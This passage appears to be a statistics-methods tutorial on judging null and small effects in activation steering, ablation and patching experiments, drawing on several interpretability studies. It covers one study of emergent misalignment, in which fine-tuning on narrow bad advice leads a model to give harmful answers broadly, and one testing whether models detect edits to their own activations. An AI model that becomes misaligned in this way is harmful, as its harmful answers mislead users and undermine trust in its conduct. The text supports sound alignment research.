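Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. The task was changing verbs to the past tense for a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish for a Llama model. In a shuffled version of each prompt, they paired the examples with the wrong answers. They then compared several edits to the activation at the shuffled prompt's final token, all meant to restore the right answer.

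Pasting in the correct prompt's activations from a chosen layer through to the last raised the logit difference between the right answer and an alternative by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. Pasting in the activation at the chosen layer alone produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, or changes of about 0.06 and −0.04. Both intervals would have fitted inside the ±0.20 band of the running example. The information may have been at other tokens, or later layers may have had to build it up. The small changes therefore don't show that the final token's activation hardly matters, even though it came from a prompt on which the model was doing the task.

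The size of the edit mattered just as much. Shih and colleagues also steered the models at that one layer with a vector averaged from attention heads on correct prompts. When they scaled the vector to the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, it produced only 0.7% of the full gain in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama. Scaling it to 77 times that difference in Qwen raised the share to 54%, and scaling it to 26 times in Llama raised it to 82%.

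A larger edit is therefore an obvious remedy, but it can make the result less specific. In Qwen, edits of the same very large size in three other directions produced 61% to 67% of the full gain, slightly more than the vector built for the task. In Llama, none of the four comparison directions produced more than 9%. A researcher who strengthens an edit until it has an effect needs controls of the same strength, and she should report how the edit compares with the natural variation in the activations. When a single-layer edit has no effect, she can also try editing several layers or tokens together.

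Two edits can differ in size even if their directions have the same length. If the activation's value along a direction is close to zero on the prompts tested, ablating that direction hardly changes the model, however important the direction is elsewhere. Eftekharizadeh measured the edits and found a related problem in the study's only result to pass its test of specificity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edit along the cue direction was about 3 times as large as the edit along one type of control direction and 12 times as large as along the other. The cue direction may have had a bigger effect only because its edit was bigger.

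### Effects that cancel in the average

The verdict in the running example is about the average drop, which can be near zero even when individual drops are large. Across the 400 prompts, the drops had an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If they follow a normal distribution, about 84% of them were above 0.20 or below −0.20.

The pattern could be systematic. Suppose half the prompts have plural subjects, with an average value of 3 along the grammatical-number direction, and half have singular subjects, with an average value of 1. Ablation sets every value to 0, which is below even the singular average, so it could harm plural verbs and help singular ones. If the average drop were 0.94 for plural subjects and −0.86 for singular subjects, the overall average would be 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.44 within each group, the overall standard deviation would be 1.0, as observed.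 But the 95% intervals for the two groups would be 0.88 to 1.00 and −0.92 to −0.80, both far outside the band.

A positive control wouldn't necessarily catch this, because a planted signal that raises the logit difference on every prompt produces no opposing effects that could cancel. The researcher should compare the spread of the drops with the spread from matched random controls. If random directions gave a standard deviation of only 0.1, a standard deviation of 1.0 would be good evidence that her direction was having an effect. She can also report singular and plural subjects separately, as long as she planned the split beforehand or tests it on new prompts. In this example, replacing the value along the direction with its average of 2, instead of 0, would probably solve the problem by moving each group towards the other.

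### Backup pathways

Networks often have more than one way to produce an answer. Redundant components do the same job at the same time, so the model can lose one without much harm. In self-repair, other components do more after an ablation and make up for part of the damage.

In an extreme case, either of two attention heads could supply the correct verb form by itself. The logit difference would be 4.0 with one or both heads working and 0 with neither. Ablating either head alone would give a drop of exactly 0, and ablating both would give 4.0. The interaction between two heads A and B is the part of the joint drop that the separate drops don't predict:

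interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

Here it is 4.0 − 0 − 0 = 4.0, so the whole effect is in the interaction.

Real models show milder versions of this. In GPT-2 small, name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues found backups for them by ablating heads in groups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured these interactions by replacing heads' outputs with those from prompts containing other names. Patching one backup head, the third in layer 10, lowered the logit difference by only 0.05. With the name movers disabled, patching the same head lowered the difference by 0.31. By the running example's standard, the estimate moved from inside the band to outside it. Another head switched from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

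The effect of a single head also depends on the direction of patching. If Y is the logit difference, the two effects are

removal effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean run, corrupted head)

restoration effect = Y(corrupted run, clean head) − Y(corrupted)

A head's interaction with the rest of the model is its removal effect minus its restoration effect. One name mover had the largest restoration effect of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its removal effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest, so its interaction was −2.281. A researcher who only removed the head's output would have badly underestimated what the head can do.

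This interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differed by one word, ranking the heads by removal and by restoration gave almost the same order (correlation 0.996). That is encouraging for the running example, although the result concerns heads and the researcher is ablating a direction. Very similar prompts can also fail to reveal part of a mechanism. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted prompts by only swapping the names, the interactions in GPT-2 small nearly vanished, but four heads that help detect the repeated name also dropped out of the top 26.

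A negative interaction doesn't identify the backup, either. Four of the backup heads in GPT-2 small had a negative interaction, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. To find out which components compensate for each other, researchers have to disable them together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so researchers need a hypothesis about which heads perform the same function.

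A related problem arises when a mechanism is spread over several routes. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to track a hidden state that changed according to fixed rules, then looked for the connections that carried it forward. With one set of rules, disabling a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect they were measuring. With another, disabling any single component removed no more than about 24%, but disabling four connections together removed 68.7%. A researcher could not have predicted from the task which case to expect.

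Even when an experiment ablates a group of heads together, the effect depends on which other heads are working. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's heads. Disabling the other 118 lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled, so those 118 heads have no single contribution that an experiment could measure.

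The planted signal in the running example would not reveal this kind of compensation, because it has one route to the verb logits and training never gave the model a backup for it. The control could pass with a gain of 0.90 while the model's own mechanism for grammatical number went largely undetected. An interval inside the band can therefore support the claim that, under this intervention, the model hardly needs this direction at this layer while the rest of the network is free to compensate. The direction might still carry grammatical number when the model runs normally. To test that, the researcher could restore the direction in a corrupted run, or ablate it together with the components most likely to replace it.

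## Wording the conclusion, with two published studies

The researcher can't write that the model doesn't use the grammatical-number direction, because the model may have backup pathways. This holds even if the interval lies inside the band and the planted signal registers. What she can write depends on where the interval lies and the result of the sensitivity check.

### Nine permitted sentences

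The table gives the strongest sentence for each combination in the running example. The check counts as passed only if the control reached the minimum gain she wrote down beforehand. The middle row uses her earlier result of 0.25 (interval 0.15 to 0.35).

| Interval | Check passed | Check failed | Check not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the band | "Ablating this direction at this layer changes the logit difference by less than 0.20 on average." | "The measured change was below 0.20, but the procedure did not register a known effect, so we draw no conclusion about the direction." | "The measured change was below 0.20. We don't know whether the procedure would have registered a larger effect." |
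| Across an edge | "The average drop could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, so we can't say whether it is large enough to matter." | "The measured drop could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, and the procedure did not register a known effect, so more prompts alone won't settle the question." | "The measured drop could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, and the procedure may understate the true effect." |
| Beyond the band | "Ablating this direction at this layer lowers the logit difference by more than 0.20 on average." | "The ablation lowered the logit difference by more than 0.20, but the procedure did not register a known effect, so the drop may be an underestimate." | "The ablation lowered the logit difference by more than 0.20. We have not calibrated the size of the effect." |

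None of these sentences mentions grammatical number. If the effect is large, the researcher can mention number only after showing that matched random controls have a smaller effect. If the effect is small, she would also have to test for backup pathways and for effects that cancel between singular and plural subjects. If the interval lies inside the band but excludes zero, she can add that the change is real but small.

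### Why a small effect depends more on the check

The sentences in the bottom row are similar, while those in the top row range from a firm bound to no conclusion. An edit that never reached the model could hardly produce an interval beyond the band, so a large effect is evidence that the instrument responds, but it doesn't show what the instrument responded to. Eftekharizadeh therefore requires a positive result to beat a control that lacks the variable in question, and treats this as necessary but not sufficient. The two edits must also be similar in size, and the comparison must isolate the variable named in the claim.

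*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a large effect whose cause is uncertain. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one topic can make it give harmful answers about unrelated topics. Before this fine-tuning, the author extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separated reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

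The effect is very large, and a random edit of the same rank doesn't reproduce it. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The paper acknowledges that the edit may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character. The data support the claim that removing these directions prevents misalignment from forming, but not the claim that the directions are specific to misalignment.

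The abstract's statement that the random control "changes nothing" should also be more exact. The 95% interval for the ratio of the control's misalignment rate to the unedited model's runs from 0.924 to 1.070, which allows a change of about 2 percentage points in either direction. Reporting that number would let readers see how small the change is next to 27.7 points. The interval also comes from one random draw of directions, so another draw might behave differently.

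### Whether a negative result can support more than "not established"

Eftekharizadeh's rule for negative results is stricter than the table's. A failed test supports only the phrase "not established", because the variable could still act through a different set of directions, a nonlinear code or components outside the tested set, and no single intervention covers all of these.

This is right for a claim about the whole mechanism, but writing "not established" for every negative result would leave out much of what the researcher in the running example learned. She would use the same words for a test on 400 prompts with a passed check, a test on 10 prompts with an interval three times as wide as the band, and an ablation at the wrong token position, even though only the first usefully limits the size of the effect.

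She can avoid the problem by stating a bound on the effect of the intervention she ran, and stating separately that the direction's wider role is not established. Eftekharizadeh makes this possible by allowing equivalence claims for the continuous outcome but not for generated text, where an edit can leave every word unchanged. In one model, Eftekharizadeh measured an effect and called it negligible. "Not established" would describe that measurement poorly, though it would fairly describe the claim that the model uses the cue when it explains itself.

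The stricter rule is a sensible default when nobody has shown that the experiment could detect a modest effect, as with the generated text in Eftekharizadeh's study.

### Asking models whether their activations had changed

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* makes a stronger negative claim and has better evidence for it. The study tests whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. In the main trials, the author changed a model's activations at layer 16 while it processed a benchmark question, then asked it whether anything had changed. In a matching sham trial, the author left the activations alone.

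The shams were needed because some models gave nearly the same answer every time. In a set of trials covering eight models, Mistral-7B claimed a change in 95% of altered runs but also in 90% of shams, counting only readable answers. Qwen2.5-7B never claimed one in either kind of run. The author therefore used AUROC to measure how well the answers separated altered runs from shams. AUROC is the probability that an altered run gets a higher score for "changed" than a sham, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

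The largest experiment produced 11,216 complete pairs and an AUROC of about 0.5007, or about seven more correct orderings per ten thousand than chance. The author rejected a test of chance performance because a sample this large would make even a trivial advantage significant. The estimate of d′, a related measure that is zero at chance, was 0.0039, and its 95% interval of 0.0017 to 0.0062 excluded zero. A test of zero effect would therefore have led to the conclusion that the models noticed the edits.

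Instead of fixing a band, the author reported the narrowest one that would pass an equivalence test (TOST). For an estimated AUROC of θ, at or above 0.5, with standard error s, the half-width at the 5% level is

(θ − 0.5) + 1.645s

The result was below 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. A stricter significance level requires a wider band, and the headline figure of 0.15 points corresponds to p < 0.0001. A band of ±0.10 points would have failed the test (p = 0.081).

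A band fitted to the data can't serve as a test, but this matters little when every plausible band is much wider. A reader who thinks a monitoring system could use an advantage of 1 point, or even 0.2, would still call this advantage negligible.

How the author scored unreadable answers matters more. The main analysis drops any pair in which the model failed to answer in the required format. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change moves d′ from 0.0039 to −0.122 (interval −0.134 to −0.109). Converted to AUROC using the ratio between the two measures in the main estimate, that is about 2 points below chance, more than ten times the headline bound of 0.15 points. The author attributes the shift to altered runs producing more unreadable answers than shams, so it is not evidence that the models detected the edits. But the headline bound allows only for sampling error under one scoring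 rule.

The paper's conclusion also applies the tight bound to all eight models, although the bound comes from only two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The experiment that covered all eight had 508 complete pairs, and its interval for d′, from −0.041 to 0.043, extends about seven times as far from zero as the tight bound.

### A probe and a trained model as sensitivity checks

The edit left a detectable trace in the activations, which rules out the explanation that the models failed because there was nothing to report. A linear probe trained to recognise altered runs from the activations at layer 16 was right on 95.8% of 48 held-out examples for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. Probes at later layers made no errors, so the trace persisted beyond the edited layer. These results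 don't show that the models' own later layers can use this information.

The shuffled probes failed the author's original criterion, which compared the largest shuffled result with a fixed threshold and so became harder to pass as the author ran more shuffles. The author explained this flaw, left the failure in the released records, and switched to comparing the real probe with the distribution of shuffled ones. The author chose this comparison after the failure, but the real probes' advantages over guessing were 6.3 and 3.3 standard deviations above the shuffled averages, so the exact criterion makes little difference.

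The positive control was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report edits along 400 random directions, then tested on 100 new ones. It reported a change in all 100 altered runs and in none of the 100 sham runs, which shows that the question, the edit and the scoring can together produce a positive result. With no errors in 100 trials of each kind, each error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

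The control was much easier than the main task in one respect, because the model had learned to do it. The control replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, whereas the main experiment's dose series multiplied activations by various factors. A yes-or-no question can also miss a weak signal that a trained model would show clearly.

Something like this seems to have happened in the original Qwen2.5-7B. It answered that nothing had changed in all 94 altered runs and all 96 shams with readable answers, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 in the altered runs and 0.86 in the shams. Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the largest of eight such results, with no correction for selecting it. The edit may simply have disrupted the model and lowered its confidence, without the model having any access to the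 cause. Even so, the null result applies only to the model's yes-or-no answers, not to everything it reports about itself.

The paper gives rules for what can be concluded from each outcome, and two of them match cells in the top row of the table. If the trained model fails or the probe finds nothing, a null result is evidence only about the instrument. If both checks succeed, a null result bounds what the tested models report under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that they lack all access to their internal states.

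By those rules, the study supports the conclusion that when Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave readable yes-or-no answers about edits at layer 16, the answers beat chance by less than 0.15 points of AUROC, although the activations contained the information and a trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B could report a similar edit. The abstract's claim to show "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect" is broader than the data support, particularly since one model's confidence tracked the edits.

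### A bound that held for 195 probes but not for 75 prompts

The persona study also tested whether a defender could remove a model's disposition to behave badly without removing its ability to write a villain on request. It extracted a direction for each, removed from the disposition direction whatever it shared with the ability direction, and ablated the remainder. Selectivity, the outcome, was the drop in the model's preference for misaligned answers minus the drop in its preference for villainous writing. A useful defence would need a clearly positive selectivity.

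Selectivity was −0.227, with a 95% interval from −0.838 to 0.347 and p = 0.43. The author had set a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the run. In standard deviations, the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside the band, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. Dividing 0.335 by 2.80 gives a standard error of about 0.12. By the earlier planning formula, a 95% interval then has an 80% chance of fitting inside ±0.39 if the true effect is zero, so the design seemed just large enough for the ±0.4 band.

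The experiment also had working controls. Ablating the main direction for villainous writing lowered the preference for such writing by 0.799 and the preference for misaligned answers by 0.048. Ablating the original disposition direction, before the subtraction, lowered the preference for misaligned answers by 0.424. The experiment could therefore detect changes in both preferences, and ablating the villain direction alone produced a selectivity of about −0.75. At this point, the result seemed to belong in the table's top-left cell.

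But the calculation treated every probe as independent. The 195 probes for misaligned answers came from 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative aligned answers. The 120 probes for villainous writing came from 24 items, each presented in five framings with the same text to score. The rest of the paper uses the prompt as its unit of analysis.

The standard error of the difference between two independent averages, measured in standard deviations, is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

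| Unit | Counts | Standard error | 95% interval extends | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 195 and 120 | 0.116 | ±0.23 | 0.32 |
| Prompt or item | 75 and 24 | 0.235 | ±0.46 | 0.66 |

The first row is close to the published figures. In the second row, the interval is too wide to fit inside ±0.4 even if the estimate were zero. The numbers depend on which standard deviation sets the scale, but the author reports that the interval extends outside the band under either convention and that the minimum detectable effect exceeds the band's half-width.

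The main text keeps to the weaker claim, a failure to reject with no equivalence bound, which is what the table allows for an interval that crosses an edge. However, one appendix says that the test establishes "an absence, not a bounded absence", which a failure to reject can't do.

The interval left the band at its lower end, where ablation harms villainous writing more than it reduces misalignment. Only the upper end matters to a defender hoping for a selective edit. If that end stayed inside the band when the author grouped the probes, a one-sided test planned in advance could still have ruled out a large selective benefit. Running that test now would require new prompts, because the author would be choosing it after seeing the result.

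### A null that depends on a list of criteria

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, reports a null result based on a list of requirements. Two OpenAI models turned five verbal theories into small programs. The theories were written either as explicit instructions about what to hold fixed and what to change, or as connected prose with the same content. The formats were assigned at random within each of 16 pairs. Panossian tested whether the instructions made the two models' programs behave more alike.

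The plan is a good example of advance commitment, because Panossian sealed it with public timestamps before the random assignments existed. A verdict of support required meeting 27 criteria under each of two methods of analysis, in each of two stages. Only 19 of these 108 evaluations passed, and the verdict was "NOT_SUPPORTED".

This verdict means that the evidence fell short of the requirements, not that the format has a negligible effect. Even if each evaluation had a 99% chance of passing and all were independent, all 108 would pass only about 34% of the time. If the theory were right, bad luck would explain far fewer than 89 failures, but a count of failed criteria puts no upper limit on the effect.

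One of the main outcomes also raises the question of sensitivity. It measured how often a program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for different theories. The scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and the plan required 0.80. These scores could mean that the two models built unrelated programs from the same words, or that the measure can't recognise related programs.

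The planned controls, such as deliberately breaking the alignment between programs, guard against a false success, but they can't show that the score would have risen if the format had worked. A positive control could give both models increasingly complete versions of the equations and check that the score rises towards 1. Without such evidence, we can learn little about the format from chance-level scores.

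A second outcome was the distance between the two models' programs for the same theory. In one stage, the instructions reduced this distance, and the result survived a correction for 20 tests under one method of analysis. Under the other method, the reduction was about a tenth as large and below the plan's minimum. This gives some reassurance that at least one measure could change, but it doesn't validate the one that stayed at chance. Panossian concludes only that the format did not produce the uniform pattern that the theory predicted, which is suitably narrow.

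### What a reader needs to redo the verdict

The persona study's author could correct the bound because the probes carried prompt identifiers. The effect of the introspection study's scoring rule is visible because its author published the result under both rules. A reader who wants to check a verdict, or try a different band, needs the following:

- The outcome in raw units, its value without the intervention, and the formula that produces it.
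- The estimate, its standard error, and the interval with its level, even when the verdict is "undecided".
- The band, the reason for its width, the date the researcher fixed it, and any later change.
- The unit of analysis, the number of independent units, and data with identifiers that let a reader regroup the rows.
- Every exclusion and unreadable answer, by condition, with the verdict under at least one other reasonable way of handling them.
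- The model, layer, token position and type of edit, with the edit's size relative to natural variation in the activations.
- The sensitivity check's expected and measured effects, with an interval, the pass criterion, and any way in which the check differed from the main experiment.
- The results for matched random controls, including how many the researcher drew.
- The number of effects tested and the correction used, including tests that the researcher planned but dropped.
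- The verdict in one sentence that names the intervention and the models and prompts it covers.
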